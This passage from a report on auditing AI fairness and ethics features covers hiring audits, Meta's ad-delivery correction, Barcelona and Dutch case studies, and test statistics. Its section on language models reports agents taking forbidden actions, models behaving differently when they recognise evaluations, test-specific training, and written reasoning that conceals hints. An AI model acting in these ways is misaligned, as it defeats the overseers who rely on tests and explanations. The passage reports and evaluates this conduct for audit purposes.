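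The published record is consistent with this explanation, but also with less flattering ones. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023, but could find 2024 successors for only 13 of them. The employers or vendors behind the other 12 may have stopped using their tools, let their audits lapse, or posted new ones that the researchers missed. An employer has to keep its summary online for only six months after it last uses a tool, so one whose page has disappeared may be complying with the law or neglecting it.

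The 13 pairs of reports don't show whether the tools became fairer. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the period the 2023 reports covered. Without version numbers, readers often couldn't tell whether the vendor had changed the software between audits. A ratio that rose from 0.75 to 0.85 could reflect a better model, a different set of employers in the pooled data, or a change in who applied.

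The defence is most plausible for vendors, who could lose many customers over one biased tool. Wright and colleagues note that developers have strong incentives to aim for the 0.8 threshold. But those incentives existed before the city's law, because US employers had used the four-fifths rule for decades. To credit Local Law 144, one would need the tools' impact ratios from before 2023, and no public record from that time covers the same tools.

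Vendors' logs could help to settle whether the law changed what employers did. Suppose 20% of one vendor's New York customers switched off automatic ranking in the months around July 2023, compared with 5% of similar customers in Chicago. The 15-point difference would be good evidence that the law led some employers to stop using the rankings. If the shares were the same, but more New York customers had rewritten their policies to say that the rankings were only advisory, the law would have changed mainly their paperwork. Neither result would show whether hiring had become fairer, because recruiters may be more biased than the software they switched off.

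## Outside tests of deployed AI systems

Employers or vendors commissioned the bias audits published in New York. Researchers can test a system without its maker's help, by sending it inputs and recording the results, or by analysing records from an organisation that uses it. These tests measure what the system does, so they can detect means-ends decoupling even when a company's policies and paperwork are in order.

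### Face analysis before and after public naming

An early audit, *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It publicly named three companies, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, whose products made many more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with other people. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that all three companies released new versions within seven months. On the same photographs, the new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women were between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points lower.

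Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.50%. The contrast with the companies named in the first audit suggests that public naming pushed companies to fix their products, but without earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, nobody knows how much they had improved. If Amazon's product had started at a 50% error rate, the rate expected from random guessing, it would have improved by almost 19 points without any publicity, slightly more than the smallest improvement among the named companies.

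The named companies could also have tuned their products to the auditors' photographs, and the scores don't show how customers used the software. Still, the error rates fell after outsiders published them, whereas the chemical industry's certificates brought no discernible reduction in emissions.

### How Meta changes who sees a housing advertisement

An advertiser on Facebook can ask to reach men and women of every race, but Meta's software may still show the advertisement mainly to some of these groups. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) give several reasons in *Into the Unknown*, including that platforms favour users they expect to respond and that some groups cost more to reach because more advertisers compete for them.

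In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over housing advertisements, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. Meta settled the same month, paying the legal maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreeing to build a correction system, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta announced the launch of this system, which it called the Variance Reduction System, for housing advertisements and promised to extend it to job and credit advertisements within a year.

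Like IBM's active debiasing, the system makes the correction itself, so it doesn't depend on anyone reading a report. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. Whenever Meta has space to show a user an advertisement, it holds an auction, and the advertisement with the highest total value wins:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality score}$$

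The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an advertisement for a flat has a bid of 2, an action rate of 2% and a quality score of 0.01. Its total value is 2 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05, so it loses to a rival with a total value of 0.06. If the advertisement has reached too few men, and showing it to this user would probably help correct that, the system might raise the bid to 3, which lifts the total value to 0.07 and wins the auction. The system can also lower bids for groups that have seen the advertisement too often.

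The software that chooses the adjustment uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the ad's audience, but does not receive the user's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustments reduce the imbalance.

### The agreed measure

Meta and the Justice Department agreed to judge the system by comparing two shares. The first is a group's share of all the advertising shown to the advertiser's target audience over the previous 30 days, which Meta calls the eligible ratio, $E_g$. The second is the group's share of showings of this particular advertisement, the delivery ratio, $D_g$. The "variance" (not the statistician's variance) is half the sum of the differences:

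$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|E_g - D_g\right|$$

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but 62% of showings go to women, the variance is half the sum of the two 12-point gaps, or 12%. Meta would have to move 12% of all showings from women to men to match the target.

The Justice Department announced that Meta would keep the variance by sex at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements, and the variance by estimated race at or below 10% for 81.0%. Imana and colleagues add that these targets apply to advertisements shown at least 1,000 times, and that Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

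Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, checked Meta's compliance. The Justice Department had to consent to the choice of firm. Guidehouse recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied and did not place any test advertisements, so it could catch an error in Meta's arithmetic more easily than an error in the totals. The pollution regulator in Gujarat would have had the same problem if it had rechecked auditors' arithmetic without sending anyone to sample the smoke.

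### What the paired advertisements showed

Imana and colleagues ran a switch-off test by buying each advertisement twice and labelling only one copy as housing. That label turns the system on. Meta may reject a housing advertisement without the label, so they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product instead. They drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of black and white men and women. Each copy ran for a day on a budget of $20. They ran six advertisements with three audiences and tested race and sex separately, which made 36 pairs.

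In all 18 pairs used to test variance by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Variance by sex was already below 5% without the system in 15 of the other 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

Outsiders can't see Meta's eligible ratios, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the results of the advertisements with the system on. This weakens the comparison, because those advertisements were bound to look fairly close to their own average. The hair product gives better evidence, because its result doesn't depend on the estimate. Black users received 60–65% of showings without the system and about 43–44% with it, so the system clearly changed who saw the advertisement.

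Meta's correction did much less when the researchers labelled the same advertisement as a job or credit offer, with Black users receiving 55–60% of showings. This test used only one product and three audiences, and Meta had not agreed to any targets outside housing. But an advertiser who had read Meta's announcement might reasonably have expected the same correction for jobs and credit. Meta may have allowed a wider gap for these ads, which an outsider could discover only by measuring the audience.

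### Whether more people saw the advertisements

The agreed measure counts the number of times an advertisement is shown, rather than the number of people who see it. Suppose Meta shows an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, so that each sex receives half the showings. If the eligible audience is also half men and half women, the variance is zero, even though 99 more men than women have seen the advertisement.

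The settlement's target also counts every advertisement equally, however often it is shown. Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race while leaving the 19% of advertisements shown most often uncorrected. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements, the top 19% accounted for 78.9% of all showings. Imana and colleagues assume that showings are distributed similarly among housing advertisements. They present this as a gap in the settlement and have no evidence that Meta used it.

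They did observe that advertisers and users were worse off with the system on. An advertisement reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement. Philosophers and computer scientists call this levelling down. For example, if an advertisement for a flat used to reach 600 men and 400 women and now reaches 380 of each, its reach is equal, but fewer women hear about the flat.

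Each test lasted only a day, and the system took a few hours to have an effect, so longer campaigns might have different costs. The researchers also found a cheaper method, which was to split the $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for black men, black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Advertisers can't do this themselves for housing ads in the United States, because platforms forbid targeting those ads by sex or race, but Meta could do it for them.

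Corpus and Koenecke tried a similar approach with a state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google. Google had shown the ads disproportionately to users it labelled male. Splitting the budget between men and women would have excluded everyone whose sex Google couldn't infer, a group that may include more poor and non-binary people, so the researchers gave these users a share too. This reduced the imbalance and cost less than targeting only men and women separately. Meta, by contrast, leaves out ads shown to users of unknown gender when it calculates the variance by sex.

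Meta's system therefore moved delivery towards the agreed target, at least for housing, but meeting the target did not bring the advertisements to more people. The settlement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026. Anyone who can buy advertisements could repeat the paired test to check whether the system has weakened since then.

### A public employment agency in Barcelona

Records from the organisation that uses a system can reveal patterns that a test of the software alone would miss. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers. An analyst there turns each vacancy into search terms, enters them into the commercial platform TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and sends the employer a shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each linking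 one candidate to one vacancy.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less even for some kinds of job:

| Kind of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
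| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

An auditor who looked only at the overall hiring figures would have missed the gaps in full-time and mid-salary jobs. But the records don't show what caused these gaps. TalentClue's maker did not tell the agency how the platform matches or ranks candidates. Analysts didn't record their search terms or whether they had used the platform's filters for sex and age. Galdón-Clavell had no data on candidates' qualifications or experience, and 24% of the records didn't list gender. The same person can appear in many records, so the differences may be less certain than the statistical tests suggest.

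The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period, which alone would have narrowed the gap. But halving both groups' rates would have left a gap of about 3.3 points, so women's position relative to men's also seems to have improved. Galdón-Clavell found no record of a deliberate intervention or a retrained model that would explain this. If the agency had introduced a fairness tool in 2018, it could easily have credited the tool with the improvement.

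The records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them while preparing the data. A selection rate can't reveal this kind of exclusion, because it covers only people in the records.

Galdón-Clavell, who works for the algorithm auditing company Eticas, recommends continuous monitoring with help from independent evaluators. Eticas could profit from that advice, but the Barcelona figures support it, since audits in 2017 and 2022 would have produced quite different findings about women.

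### Student grants in the Netherlands

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a simple scoring rule to help decide which students to investigate for grant fraud. Students received a larger grant if they lived away from their parents, and the agency wanted to find those who had given a false address. The rule had three inputs and gave higher scores to students who were in vocational education, were younger or lived closer to their parents.

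Although none of the rule's three inputs was ethnicity, it contributed to indirect discrimination against students who were born outside Europe or had a parent born outside Europe. It remained in use for more than ten years and scored over 350,000 students. In 2024 the education minister apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on ethnicity. Their software repeatedly divided the students of 2014 into groups, looking for groups that the rule treated differently. It produced three. National statistics then gave an estimate of how many students in each group had a non-European background:

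| Group | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly vocational, living closer to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| Mostly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| University, mostly living far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

As a rough estimate from these figures, the rule would have rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 18% of other students, if background made no difference to the rating within each group. The real gap could be larger or smaller, because ratings can also differ by background within a group.

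The software formed its groups from the same three inputs that the rule used, so it was likely to find groups with different scores. An auditor would have needed the national statistics, or a good guess, to see the connection with migration. The study also couldn't establish how well the rule predicted fraud, because the agency had manually reviewed only 3,179 students.

Several developers in the toolkit exercise tried to make a model fair by removing sensitive attributes, but the Dutch rule discriminated even though it did not include ethnicity.

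### Language models and their published rules

Developers of language models publish rules for how their models should behave, and outsiders can test the models against them. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) did this for 16 models in *SpecEval*. They took 118 rules from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then used one language model to write 20 prompts for each rule and another to judge whether each answer followed it.

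In the main comparison, each company's model judged its own answers against that company's rules. Anthropic's model complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. The scores were similar when Ahmed and colleagues averaged the verdicts of judges from all three companies, so favouritism probably doesn't explain them. But the comparison put Google at a disadvantage, because its rules came from a 2022 research project called Sparrow rather than a document written for the Gemini models tested.

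A low score can also reflect a badly written rule. One of OpenAI's rules required models to respond to emergencies with a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save a life. Two rules can also be incompatible, so a model has to break one of them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 queries that forced models to trade one principle against another, and found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities.

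*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, published in May 2026, used an AI agent to put models in adversarial situations and found that newer models broke their developers' rules less often. Claude Sonnet 4 broke Anthropic's rules in 15.0% of cases, compared with 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's rules in 11.7% of cases, compared with 3.6% for GPT-5.2. These percentages aren't comparable with SpecEval's because the situations and scoring were different.

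A third test produced much worse results for some models. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) placed 16 models in scenarios involving actions that their makers' usage policies prohibit. The share of runs in which a model took a forbidden action ranged from 2% (Claude Opus 4.8) to 79% (Grok 4.3), and was above half for nine of the 16. Usage policies mainly tell customers what they may do, so a model that helps a customer break one does not necessarily break its maker's promises about how the model will behave. But the results show that a written prohibition is a poor guide to what a model will refuse. Instructing the models to follow the law raised average legal compliance only from 31% to 44%.

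*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own tests of whether models follow its rules. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should report how closely their models follow the rules and how they ensure this. Outsiders could then check the reported figures.

Anthropic cautions that a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation, a problem that smoke readings don't have. It also advises against assuming that failures are as common in everyday use as in tests where researchers deliberately searched for them.

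A developer can also improve a test score without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) showed this with older Claude models. Training a model on cases resembling a particular test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, cutting its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero even though the training cases looked quite different from the test. Outside testers therefore need cases the developer hasn't seen. The same applies to hiring software if the vendor can find out which applications the auditor will use.

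### Whether explanations match the model

Two explanation methods can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose a lender's model deducts 10 points for a low income, and 30 points if the applicant has heavy debt, a short credit history or both. An applicant with all three problems loses 40 points. One method changes each input separately and records how much the score rises. Correcting the income adds 10 points, but correcting only the debt or only the credit history adds nothing, because the other still triggers the 30-point deduction. Income is therefore the main reason by this method. The Shapley value splits the 30 points equally between debt and credit history, so each gets 15 and ranks above income.

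*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six popular attribution methods on tables, text and images, and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. A lender could therefore choose the method that gives the most convenient reason for rejecting a borrower. Even when methods agree, they could be wrong because they share the same fault.

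A better test is to change the model and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned numbers in image-recognition models with random ones. The models could no longer recognise anything, but some explanation methods still highlighted much the same parts of the picture. Those explanations can't have depended much on what the model had learned.

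Language models can explain themselves in words, which are easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates may be different for current ones. A tester could use the same method on hiring software that writes reasons for its rankings, by adding a detail that changes a candidate's rank and checking whether the reasons mention it.

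People can also make explanations misleading on purpose, so a plausible explanation from the company under examination is weak evidence of how its model works.

### Customers' settings and later decisions

An outside test applies to the version and settings the tester used, which may differ from a customer's. Suppose a researcher sends 100 men's and 100 women's applications through a vendor's ranking software and finds no difference between the groups, but one customer has switched on a filter that removes anyone with a recent career break of more than six months. If the filter would remove five of the men and 20 of the women, that employer's applicants face a disparity the researcher didn't see. A researcher could also find a disparity that a customer's applicants don't face, if the customer has turned on a correction that the researcher's copy lacked.

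Language models' behavior varies in the same way, because companies add their own instructions when they build products on them. A model that follows its developer's rules in a laboratory may behave differently inside a recruitment service that tells it to prefer candidates from certain employers.

People then decide what to do with the output. Imana and colleagues could measure who saw an advertisement but not who rented a home. Barcelona Activa did not systematically collect information on what employers did with its shortlists. In the Netherlands, staff used the risk ratings to choose whom to investigate, so a student's treatment depended on the staff's judgment as well as on the rule.

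Researchers can include these later decisions by sending matched applications to an employer and counting invitations to interview. If women receive fewer invitations than equally qualified men, the employer's process as a whole treats them worse. But the software, its settings or the recruiters could be responsible, and an outsider who sees only the invitations can't tell which. Someone with access to the employer's system could rerun the same applications with one setting changed.

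## How to test whether an ethics feature changes decisions

An assessor who changes one setting and reruns applications is testing only the last of the four links between a feature and an outcome. If nobody's result changes, the assessor still has to find out why, since the feature may never have run or staff may have ignored it. Checking the links in order usually takes less work.

Before looking at any records, the assessor should write down the purpose the employer gave when it adopted the feature, which decisions the feature ought to affect, and how big a change would matter. Otherwise, the assessor could pick whichever figure happened to improve and treat it as evidence that the feature works. The records should cover at least a year, including months when the employer expected no audit.

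### The record that tests each link

| Link | Record | Sign of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | Configuration files and their history | The feature is off, or covers the wrong jobs |
| Run | Run logs | Runs fail, or leave out most applications |
| Acted on | Access logs, tickets and overrides after a warning | Staff do the same with or without a warning |
| Decisions changed | Decisions and outcomes with the feature on and off | The same people get interviews |

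A feature can be on and still be unable to produce a result. If a monthly fairness check needs 100 applications to run, and a small office receives 30 a month, the check will never report on that office. The history of the configuration file matters too, because someone may have switched the feature on a week before an audit.

A feature's run logs show what share of decisions it covered. Suppose a monthly report on job applications failed to run in three months of the year, and in the other nine it covered only head-office jobs, which attract 40% of applications. If applications arrive evenly through the year, the report covered 30% of them (0.75 × 0.40).

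To test the third link, the assessor traces what happened after each warning. Suppose the report showed ten warnings that the impact ratio for women was below 0.8. The assessor looks up who opened the report each time, whether anyone created a ticket (an entry in the system where staff record problems and fixes), and what changed as a result. Perhaps six warnings led to tickets, but staff closed four of those without changing anything.

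The assessor should compare how often recruiters override the software's ranking after a warning with how often they do so at other times. If recruiters overrode 5% of rankings after a warning and 5% in other months, the warnings probably had no effect on overrides. The assessor should extract the override records directly where possible, or check a sample of those the company supplies, because a company can leave out awkward ones.

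### How the losses multiply

A vendor can use the same steps to estimate how many of its customers benefit. Suppose 80% of customers have the feature on, 30% of those run it, 20% of those act on the results, and half of those actions work. The share of customers whose outcomes improve is

$$0.80 \times 0.30 \times 0.20 \times 0.50 = 0.024$$

or 2.4%. Out of 1,000 customers, 800 have the feature on, 240 run it, 48 act and 24 get better outcomes. The vendor could truthfully advertise that 80% of its customers have the feature on.

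If the later percentages stayed the same, switching the feature on for the other 200 customers would raise the final share only to 3%, while getting everyone who runs it to act would raise it to 12%. But the 240 customers who chose to run the feature are probably more interested in it than the 560 who didn't, so if the vendor made it run automatically, fewer than 20% of those 560 might act on it.

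### The switch-off test

A switch-off test is simplest for a feature that changes scores by itself, such as IBM's active debiasing. The tester runs the same applications through the same version of the software, once with the feature on and once with it off, and counts the people whose results differ. If the software always gives the same application the same score under the same settings, any difference comes from the feature. Comparing only selection rates could miss the effect. If 100 women gain an interview and 100 other women lose one, the rate for women stays the same even though 200 results changed.

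Rerunning applications can't show how recruiters would respond to the new scores. To find out, the employer can score a random half of new applications with the feature on and the rest with it off, then compare whom the recruiters select.

Suppose each half, or arm, contains 2,000 women, and recruiters select 40% of them with the feature on and 38% with it off. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the tester divides it by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance:

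$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/n}} = \frac{0.40 - 0.38}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.39 \times 0.61 / 2000}} \approx 1.3$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two selection rates, $\bar{p}$ is their average, and $n$ is the number of women in each arm. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens in 5% of tests when the feature does nothing. About 19% of such tests give a $z$ at least as far from zero as 1.3, so the tester can't distinguish this difference from chance.

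The test was too small for the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 40% and 38% (80% power, in statistical terms), the tester needs about 9,300 women in each arm:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.38 \times 0.62)}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}300$$

The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 2,000 in each arm, the test has that chance only if the difference is at least about 4.3 percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting a one-point difference, it would need about 37,500 in each arm.

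These numbers apply only to women's selection rate. Testing whether the feature narrowed the gap between men and women by two points requires about twice as many women, plus an equal number of men, because the men's rates also vary by chance.

The formula also assumes that each decision is independent. That fails when applicants from both arms compete for the same interviews, because one arm may gain places at the other's expense, which exaggerates the difference. Assigning whole job openings is then safer. A monthly report influences recruiters rather than single applications, so the tester has to assign recruiters or offices. One strict recruiter can then lower the rate for a whole batch of applications. If each recruiter handles 50 of the applications and differences between recruiters account for 2% of the variation in decisions, the tester needs about 18,400 women in each arm instead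 of 9,300.

Rerunning the same applications with the feature on and off takes far fewer cases. Suppose that with the feature on, 140 of 2,000 women gain a place and 100 lose one, a net gain of 40 and the same two-point rise as before. Only these 240 changes matter, and $z$ is 40/√240, or about 2.6. The tester can be fairly confident that the feature would also lead the software to select more women from similar applicants in future.

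### When the test finds no difference

A test that finds no effect doesn't prove that the feature does nothing. Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that a significance test can reject a hypothesis but can't confirm one. In the example with 2,000 women in each arm, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from a fall of about one percentage point to a rise of five, so the feature could be useless or quite valuable.

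A tester can call a feature ineffective only if the range of plausible effects excludes every effect large enough to matter. If a test with 20,000 women in each group found a difference of 0.2 percentage points, the range would run from about −0.8 to +1.2, which rules out the two-point improvement the employer had hoped for.

Cen and Alur also point out that the choice of hypothesis determines who bears the burden of proof. A company benefits from supplying little data if the auditor presumes that it complies until the evidence shows otherwise, but has a reason to supply more if the auditor presumes that it doesn't. For ethics features, it seems fair to make a vendor prove any effect it advertises, and to make a critic who calls the feature useless rule out any effect large enough to matter.

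A tester who runs 20 independent comparisons on a feature that does nothing has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result at the 5% level. The tester should therefore choose the main comparison in advance and report how many others they ran.

### When random assignment is impossible

An employer may refuse to randomize which applicants the feature applies to, but employers often introduce software one office at a time, and the offices still waiting can serve as a comparison group. Suppose some offices switch the feature on in March and the rest wait until September. As in the diversity studies, the tester compares the changes in the two groups. If women's selection rate rises by five percentage points between winter and summer in the first group and by three in the second, the estimated effect is two percentage points.

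This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if the most enthusiastic offices volunteered to go first. The employer should therefore choose the order at random if it can. If it can't, the tester should check whether the gap between the two groups was already widening before March.

Another option is to replay past cases. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) scores each application as submitted, then scores it again with protected traits and their proxies set to the values of the most favoured group. If the decision changes, those inputs affected it. An auditor only needs to be able to submit applications and see the scores.

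Barach tested the method on two public datasets, one of census incomes and one of predictions about reoffending, but not on a working hiring system. On the census data, a review of the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed by the protected traits, while a review based on group membership found 6%. This comparison favors the method, because Barach defines harm by the same kind of rescoring that produces the ranking. The method also misses any stand-in for a protected trait that the auditor hasn't listed.

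Barach's replay tests only the model, but a tester can combine it with a switch-off test to check the ethics feature too. If changing the protected traits reverses 120 decisions with the debiasing feature off and 30 with it on, the feature has made the software depend less on those traits.

### What each level of access permits

Cen and Alur compare four kinds of access that an auditor might have to an AI system. With the training data, an auditor can check whether it underrepresents a group, but developers can build very different models from the same data. With the training procedure, an auditor can see what the developer set the system to optimise. Around 2017, for example, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes in its news feed, which unintentionally amplified emotional posts. Cen and Alur think that an earlier audit might have made the company justify that choice.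 The third kind is the model's "skeleton", which shows how its parts fit together without the numbers it learned. An auditor could use it to check whether a debiasing step exists, but not how much the step changes.

The fourth is access to the trained model. The weakest form is black-box access, in which the auditor submits inputs and sees outputs. Cen and Alur liken this to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect every component. They argue that auditors need at least this much, because only the trained model shows how the particular system behaves. Black-box access also lets a company protect its trade secrets, but it can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

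To test for decoupling, an auditor must be able to turn the feature off and compare decisions made with and without it. The auditor also needs the employer's configuration, logs and tickets, which a vendor's model doesn't contain. The auditor has little need to see the model's learned parameters, except to find out why the feature failed.

Auditors also have to decide how much of the testing to do themselves. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the company runs the tests and the auditor examines its evidence. They work for the audit firm BABL AI and base their own procedures on verification. Verification is more efficient for companies with internal audit teams, and auditors may judge other people's tests more impartially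 than their own, but they acknowledge that direct assessment may better prevent rubber-stamping.

To detect decoupling, auditors have strong reason to assess the fourth link directly, because a company that keeps a feature for show may have excellent paperwork. An auditor could check the company's records for the first three links and then personally rerun a few hundred applications.

### Evidence that ethics staff have authority

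If staff keep ignoring warnings, the assessor needs to know whether anyone had the power to make them act. The budget gives a first indication. For example, if a company launches 40 products a year and each needs six weeks of one reviewer's time, two reviewers who each work 46 weeks a year can properly review only about 15, whatever the policy requires.

A written power to delay a launch is better evidence that ethics staff can affect decisions than an impressive job title, and a dated case in which someone used that power is better still. The assessor should ask for the planned and actual launch dates, the objection and the decision-maker's name. A year without delays may mean that the staff are powerless or that product teams fix problems early. The staff's objections can help show which is more likely. If they objected to 12 products and ten launched unchanged on the planned date, early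 fixes probably don't explain the lack of delays.

US prosecutors face a similar problem when a company accused of a crime points to its compliance programme. They use the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) to help decide on charges and penalties. Its three main questions are whether the programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and power, and whether it works in practice. Many of the detailed questions adapt easily to an ethics function:

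| Prosecutors' question about compliance | Equivalent record for an ethics function |
|---|---|
| Has the company stopped or modified deals because of compliance concerns? | Launches that ethics staff delayed or changed |
| Has it denied requests for resources? | Refused requests, with the reasons |
| How do compliance resources compare with those elsewhere in the company? | Spending on fairness tests and on the product itself |
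| Can compliance staff get the data they need in time? | Ethics staff's access to decision records |
| How quickly can the company correct AI decisions that conflict with its values? | Dates of each warning and each fix |

The question about deals is especially useful because it concerns something the company gave up. A company could still briefly delay a minor product for show, so the assessor should ask it to name the most expensive change its ethics staff ever obtained.

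The Justice Department says that its questions are neither a checklist nor a formula. It accepts that misconduct doesn't by itself mean that a programme failed, and treats detecting misconduct as strong evidence that the programme worked. An assessor should likewise give a fairness monitor credit for finding a disparity, as long as someone then fixed it. Under a department-wide enforcement policy adopted in 2026, the department still expects companies to find and address the causes of misconduct, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First Ever Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

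On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", its term for advanced AI. One official encouraged companies to limit what AI agents may do, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the memo, technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not by themselves establish effectiveness. The memo creates no new legal obligations, however, and requires no particular testing method.

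Both documents concern crimes, while the hiring disputes discussed so far are civil cases. An assessor can borrow these questions to test a fairness tool, but that doesn't mean prosecutors would ever examine the tool.

### Pretence, confusion and lack of capacity

Crilly and colleagues' comparison of matched companies suggests how to tell pretence from confusion. They studied two food and drink companies, which they call Edible and Consumption, in a sector where outsiders could easily be misled about what companies did. Managers at both companies disagreed about what social responsibility meant. Edible's managers saw it mainly as a source of business opportunities, and the company put its policies into practice. Consumption's managers saw it mainly as a way to reduce risks and costs, and the company did much less. Crilly and colleagues call Consumption's response "faking it", in which managers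 exploit outsiders' ignorance when they see little to gain from real change.

In high technology, outsiders knew more but wanted different things. Managers at a company called Smart agreed on their responsibilities and acted on them, while managers at Silicon disagreed and the company did little, even though they tended to see opportunities. This is "muddling through", in which an unplanned gap opens.

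An assessor can distinguish confusion from pretence by interviewing managers separately about what the fairness report is for. If the personnel manager thinks the lawyers read it, and the lawyers think it is for the vendor, confusion is more likely. If everyone agrees that it exists to satisfy customers and that nobody needs to open it, pretence is more likely. But the study was small, and motive doesn't determine whether a company carries out its policies. One bank's managers emphasised risk in an industry that outsiders understood poorly, yet the bank carried out its policies.

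Lack of capacity leaves different traces, such as failed runs, unanswered requests for training, or a ticket that has waited months for an engineer. The best way to test this explanation is to remove the obstacle, for example by configuring the report, training two members of staff and giving them half a day a month to deal with it. If they start acting on warnings, they probably lacked time or skill. If they still ignore the report, lack of capacity does not explain their inaction.

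Which results a company neglects can also help show why it neglects them. A company without enough staff should overlook good and bad results about equally often. Suppose 12 of 24 reports were favourable, and the company sent customers 11 of those but only one of the 12 unfavourable reports. A staff shortage can't easily explain that, although legal advice might. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2016), in *Grammar of decoupling*, propose that deception shows in the language of a company's statements rather than their content. For a single company, wording is weaker evidence than records of which results it shared.

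### False alarms

A feature may change nothing because the model already met the standard. The tester can check this by putting a fault into a copy of the system, for instance by deducting ten points from every woman's score. If the monitor raises a warning and the debiasing tool restores the scores, both work and changed nothing earlier because there was no fault to fix. With a senior manager's permission, the tester can also send the warning to staff to see whether anyone responds, as long as the faulty copy makes no real decisions.

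If a vendor uses a release check to reject every biased version before launch, turning the check off for the version on sale will change nothing. The check can then look useless even though it affected which version was released. To test it, the tester should ask for the rejected versions and compare them with the ones that replaced them.

A switch-off test can also underestimate the effect of a report that has taught people something. Recruiters who have read it for a year may have stopped penalising career breaks, and they may not start again when the employer removes it. Their decisions would then look the same with the report on and off, even though it changed how they work. To detect this, the employer would have to give the report to recruiters who have never seen it and compare their decisions with those of similar recruiters who don't have it.
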